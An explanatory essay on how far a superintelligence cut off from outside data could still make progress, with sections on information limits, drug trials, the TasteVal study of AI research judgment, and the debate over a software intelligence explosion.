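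A stronger model that meets the conditions of the test would be hard to build. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The best current models learned from far more text, but that text covers relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a modern model to act as if it lived at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events.

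Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have a limitation that greater size would not fix. Zahavy accepts that they are good at induction, which finds general patterns in many examples, and are rapidly mastering deduction. But Einstein had too little data to reach his axioms by induction, and he could not have deduced them, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks that Einstein needed abduction, which invents a new explanation for something puzzling, and that language models are structurally incapable of it. Models that could simulate the physical world might do better.

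An experiment with simulated planets offers some support. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains that they wanted to know whether AI had progressed from making good predictions to understanding what lies behind them. Their model predicted orbits well, but according to 张 it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. A single law would have been far simpler, so the model seems to have lacked a strong enough preference for simplicity.

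This is evidence about one model and one way of training it. "Structurally incapable" is a much stronger claim, and the results in mathematics make it harder to defend. Mullainathan considers AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions, though it combined ideas from the existing literature.

Invented worlds could provide a fairer test, because nobody has published the answers. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing whether AI systems can find simple theories of artificial worlds with hidden laws. If they can but still don't produce a successor to general relativity, the obstacle may be that the remaining theories of physics are very complicated, or that nobody can carry out the experiments needed to test them.

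### What simulation can and can't supply

Once physicists have evidence for a law, they can compute many of its consequences, such as the positions of the Moon and planets in Bennett's table. Engineers similarly use simulations to find out how a bridge will respond to wind before they build it.

One limit is computing resources. An exact quantum description of 50 particles, each with two possible states, generally takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each. Each extra particle doubles this. Chemists therefore use approximations, and often need measurements to learn how far to trust those approximations. Large quantum computers could reduce the resources needed.

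A faster computer would help less with chaos, which makes small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after ten million years, and 150 million kilometres after a hundred million. By then, astronomers could no longer predict which side of the Sun the Earth would be on. To extend the forecast by ten million years, they would have to measure the starting positions ten times more accurately.

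Often the starting conditions are unknown. The laws of physics alone don't determine how many trees are in a particular forest, or which proteins are in a particular patient's lungs. A computer could simulate many possible patients, but by the data processing inequality, the simulations can't add information about which one matches the real patient.

### A drug that still needs a trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the highest-dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group had 17, so the true difference could be much larger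 or smaller.

Insilico's announcement *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) reports that a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, began on 9 September. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

AI could shorten the search for a molecule because chemists and biologists had already collected a lot of evidence about proteins and how drugs bind to them. Doctors can't tell from that evidence whether the molecule will help most patients or what rare side effects it has, so they will have to follow patients for months.

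## How far would a superintelligence depend on outside sources?

A drug trial needs patients, however clever its designers are. To see how far this dependence goes, we can imagine a superintelligence, an AI system far better than any person at almost every intellectual task, sealed in a data centre. It keeps its computers, electricity and everything it has already learned, but nothing new comes in.

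By the data processing inequality, a system sealed off from outside sources can never have more information about the outside world than its stored data carried when it was sealed. This limit stays constant for facts about the past, but falls for facts about the present as the world changes. Suppose the system knows that a light in a distant house is on, and that each day there is a 10% chance that someone flips the switch. After ten days, it has only 0.008 bits of information about whether the light is on, so even a superintelligence would guess hardly better than chance.

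A superintelligence cut off from outside sources could keep making discoveries in mathematics for as long as it had computing power, although no program can reach some mathematical truths. It would already have the axioms, infinitely many theorems follow from them, and the theorems don't go out of date. It could also keep working out the consequences of known physical laws.

A single problem can show both what calculation can discover and where it needs more data. In December 2004 astronomers estimated a 2.7% chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in April 2029. The figure followed from their observations and the law of gravity, but nobody knew it until they did the calculation. More calculation on the same observations could have made the estimate more precise, but couldn't have settled whether Apophis would hit. Astronomers then found Apophis in images from the previous March,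 and the longer record of its path let them rule out a collision in 2029. A sealed system could have ruled it out too, but only if it already had those images in its archive.

Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways a learner can be open-ended. It can search further through the consequences of the evidence it has, or it can acquire new evidence. The sealed superintelligence can still do the first but not the second, and how much that matters depends on what we ask it.

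### What different questions need

| Kind of question | Example | Input needed besides computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Is this 500-digit number prime? | The number and the axioms |
| Cryptography | Can anyone forge this digital signature? | The published design and public key |
| Engineering under known laws | Will this bridge survive a gale? | Measurements of the materials and the site |
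| Biology | Will this drug damage some patients' livers? | Measurements of cells, animals or patients |
| History | What did this burnt scroll say? | The scroll, or some other surviving trace |
| Present wishes | What does Ana want for dinner? | Ana, or recent evidence about her |

Cryptography doesn't fit entirely in its row. RSA does, because the public key determines the private one, but the one-time pad doesn't. Suppose a general secretly agrees on a coin toss with the recipient, then sends an order to attack or wait. If the coin landed heads, the message means what it says, and if it landed tails, it means the opposite. An enemy who intercepts the word "attack" learns nothing about the real order. Shannon proved in the 1940s that this works for messages of any length, as long as the sender uses a fresh, secret coin toss for every bit. No future computer will break such a cipher, because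 the intercepted text doesn't determine the original message.

A good engineer can sometimes do without a measurement. Suppose the clay under a bridge can bear somewhere between 200 and 400 kilopascals of pressure. A foundation designed for 200 will hold, although it will be larger than necessary if the clay is stronger. A superintelligence might therefore need fewer facts than we would expect to build things that work, if it uses extra material.

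A superintelligence would find it harder to do without outside data in biology, where evolution has left many details that the laws of physics don't determine. For example, if a drug has a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000, doctors would have to follow about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A system that understood the mechanism might predict the side effect before any case appeared, but it would still need measurements of the proteins involved and of how they vary between people.

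Historical evidence can be lost permanently. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal. Researchers have since scanned some of the scrolls with X-rays, and in 2023 a student, Luke Farritor, trained a model that picked out the Greek word for "purple" from faint textures in a scan. Finding the word took both new data from the scan and computation to read it. But if a Roman reader said something while unrolling that scroll, and nobody wrote it down, there is probably nothing left to scan. If so, a superintelligence with every instrument in the world could no more recover those words than one without access to outside sources.

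### How much measurement can thinking replace?

Reasoning can't replace a measurement that nobody made, but it can greatly reduce how many measurements a question takes. A coin puzzle illustrates both points. One of 729 coins is slightly heavier than the rest, and we have a balance with two pans to find it. If we compare the coins in pairs, we might need 364 weighings. If we instead put 243 coins in each pan and leave 243 on the table, the balance shows which group contains the heavy coin. We can then split that group into thirds and repeat, which finds the coin in six weighings.

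A superintelligence couldn't guarantee finding the coin in five weighings. Each weighing has three possible results, so it gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and picking out one coin from 729 takes log₂ 729, or about 9.5 bits. Thinking reduced the number of weighings from hundreds to six, but more thinking can't remove the need to weigh the coins.

As Grosso and colleagues describe, the Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its selection systems have microseconds to select the ones that look interesting. The rest are permanently lost. Physicists who reason better about what to keep will learn more from the same machine, but only if they do that reasoning before the collisions happen.

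Sometimes research is limited by how often an event occurs in nature. Grosso and colleagues note that dark matter signals may occur less than once a year per ton of detector material. A ten-ton detector would then record fewer than ten a year, however intelligent the system analysing them. A superintelligence could design a bigger or more sensitive detector, but someone or something would still have to build it.

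### Waiting for cells and patients

In the 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, replied to people who expected a superintelligence to cure ageing soon after it appeared. He coined the title word for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. He argued that a system that had read everything ever published about ageing still couldn't deduce a cure, because nobody has done the experiments that would settle the open questions. Those experiments take time, since cells divide and animals age at their own pace. Computer simulations are faster, but researchers have to check them against real cells.

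Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay lists several limits on what even a vast number of AI geniuses could do, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics. His example of missing data is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He still predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that intelligence finds ways around such limits over time, for example by inventing better instruments or laboratory methods that replace slow animal tests.

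To see what this forecast requires, suppose a research project now takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would only halve the time, to five years. A tenfold speed-up, to one year, would also require cutting the waiting by four-fifths. Researchers could do this by running experiments in parallel, measuring more in each one, or skipping those that better planning makes unnecessary.

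Kelly is right that the waiting can't fall to zero, and Amodei doesn't claim that it can. They disagree about how much of it is avoidable. In the coin puzzle, a better plan avoided 98% of the weighings, but nobody knows what share of biology experiments better planning could avoid. Some of those experiments also depend on the results of earlier ones, which limits how many can run at once.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. One constraint they point to is the harm that mistakes can do. A game-playing program can lose millions of games against itself without hurting anyone, but a self-driving car has to be tested on real roads, where errors can kill people, so its developers can't collect experience as fast as their computers allow. Bankless'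 *AI DEBATE*, a discussion between Narayanan and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, summarises Narayanan's view of AI as powerful but controllable, and slow to reshape society.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance decides so much of the outcome. If, for example, even a perfect reasoner could call only 80% of close elections correctly from the available evidence, and the best human forecasters already manage 78%, a superintelligence could improve on them by at most two percentage points. The inequality guarantees that such a limit on accuracy exists, but not that people are near it. Forecasters would have to compete with AI systems to find that out.

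### Is AI research a closed activity?

AI research might seem not to depend on outside sources, because its experiments happen inside computers. The code, the data and the random seed determine the result of a training run. If a sealed system holds all three, the run is pure computation, apart from timings and small irregularities in the hardware. A researcher who is unsure how the run will turn out is therefore unsure about a consequence of information the system already holds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a deliberately extreme example, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so never need to run the experiment.

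In practice computation is expensive, so a researcher's choice of experiments matters a great deal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make that choice, using eight new research problems on topics such as selecting training data. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two try each problem under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

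A model's compute multiplier is the time the best expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours for what took the best expert 40. Because there were only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Two further experiments suggest that thinking can partly replace computing experiments. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had either written 200,000 tokens or received the result. The model often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping a run early. It used experiments about 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

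In the other, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. Running an experiment with a predictable result wastes computing power because it yields little information. If a researcher is 95% sure that a change will help, testing it yields 0.29 bits on average, compared with a full bit when the odds are even. Simply guessing that each score would match the previous one gives a baseline error, and random variation in training makes some error unavoidable. The best models had closed about half the gap between the two. At the current rate, models would close 90% of it by around October 2030.

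Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it could easily have mistaken luck for progress. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found no components new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. The models could search the web, so these runs weren't strictly closed.

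### The dispute over experiments

If AI systems take over AI research, their improvements could speed up further improvements without any new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It would be a dramatic case of a system getting better mainly by computation. The main objection is that research needs experiments, which need computing power, and the supply of chips would be fixed.

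The research group Epoch AI has made this objection with a formula that economists use for factories, which Forethought sets out in detail. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *C* the amount of computing power, both as multiples of today's. Then the speed of progress, also compared with today's, is

(½*C*ᵖ + ½*L*ᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ

where *p* measures how easily one input can replace the other. An estimate for American manufacturing puts *p* at about −0.4. If *C* stays at 1 and AI supplies a thousand times more labour, progress becomes 4.9 times faster. With unlimited labour it becomes only 5.7 times faster, because everyone is waiting for the chips. If *p* is −0.2, the same two figures are about 10 and 32.

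Forethought doubts that estimates from factories apply here. They come from places where the ratio of workers to machines roughly doubled rather than rising a thousandfold, and they measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments. For a decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so fewer experiments near that size have been possible, yet progress hasn't slowed down. This counts against the possible objection that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative.

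That last reply isn't decisive, because some breakthroughs, such as the transformer, show their benefits only at large scale. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this difficulty. Automated researchers who could run only small experiments might test an idea like the transformer, see little benefit and move on. The 2025 article ends with a 10–40% chance that, despite the shortage of chips, software improvements could have the same effect within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

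Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, had much the same disagreement in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Erdil describes the scenario as having a fixed pool of computing power and, apart from synthetic data, a roughly fixed amount of data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in it, and puts the chance at perhaps 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and expects AI's present inefficiency at learning from data to disappear quickly once AI research is automated.

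Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast an intelligence explosion could happen in a sealed data centre, but neither needs to reject any theorem about information. Such an explosion would produce systems that extract more from the data they hold, which the inequality allows up to its ceiling.

### Can a sealed system learn how to learn?

A system that is excellent at AI research may still know little about running a hospital. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it wouldn't need that knowledge in advance. The learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Automated researchers could likewise develop a learning algorithm on tasks inside the data centre and then apply it to hospitals, where it might need no more examples than a human trainee does.

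Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that researchers can tell whether one learning algorithm is better than another without a varied supply of real problems. In a sealed data centre they would have only their own tests, and could end up with a system that excels at the tests and little else. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI system can practise in an artificial environment perhaps billions of times. But there it learns to succeed under the designers' rules, which may or may not resemble the world's.

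In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thinks good tests are available, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A study that Patel commissioned found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better network designs did. The better data came mainly from improved filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in anything else.

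In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which the model couldn't see how its work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The model built its own tests, often from public datasets it picked as likely matches for the hidden one. A system cut off from outside sources would have only the datasets it already had.

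Both sides may be partly right. A sealed system could probably become a much better learner, since it already holds a huge variety of problems and could check its progress on problems it had set aside, but it would still have nothing new to learn from. Forethought agrees that AI will need real-world data for real-world tasks, and expects most of it to be collected after the intelligence explosion. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience.

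### Depending on the world without depending on people

It's often unclear in this dispute whether a superintelligence would need people or only access to the world. Today's models get most of their information about the world from human writing, so the two needs are easy to confuse. But when a model learns the mass of the electron from a textbook, people are passing on a measurement made with an instrument. A system with its own instruments could measure the mass itself, so it wouldn't need the textbook.

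Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from isolation. An AI scientist could read sensors, run experiments and submit its ideas to independent checks with hardly any human help. It would be autonomous but not isolated, because outside evidence could still prove it wrong. The researchers' objection to closed training loops doesn't apply to such a system, although in unfamiliar areas of science it would have to invent the tests as well as the theories.

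David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data is running out as a source of progress. They expect future AI systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Like Felin and Holweg, they point out that a system that only imitates people inherits the mistaken beliefs of its time, which people have overcome by experimenting. Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements, such as a patient's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Such systems would depend less on people but more on the world, so the argument doesn't support the idea of a sealed superintelligence.

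Robots operating instruments could in principle supply most of the measurements that science needs, but they are less useful for finding out what people want. A heart monitor can show that someone's pulse is high, but not whether she would rather be fitter or have her evenings free. Silver and Sutton account for this by letting users state their goals and say whether they are satisfied with the result.

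Much of this information exists in traces people leave behind, such as messages, purchases and search histories. A superintelligence that had read all of Ana's messages might guess her dinner order better than her friends. But those messages contain limited information about what she wants tonight, and that information goes out of date. Not everyone agrees to share such traces, either. Forethought notes that companies often buy AI services only if the seller promises never to train on their data.

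Reed makes the stronger claim that some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody can look up how much people will pay for a product they have never imagined, because they form a preference only when someone offers it to them. Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. So even a perfect record of everyone's past behaviour might not be enough. A good enough model of Ana's mind might predict preferences she hasn't formed yet, but building one would take very detailed data about her.

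Asking people doesn't always give a clear answer either. Anthropic built a test of research judgment from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that other human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. No instrument can settle a question like this, and a system also has to learn that people disagree about it.

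A correct prediction of what people want isn't always enough. If a superintelligence predicted every vote in an election correctly, it would know who was going to win, but nobody would be elected until people voted. People also have to sign contracts and consent to operations themselves, however well a system can predict their decisions.
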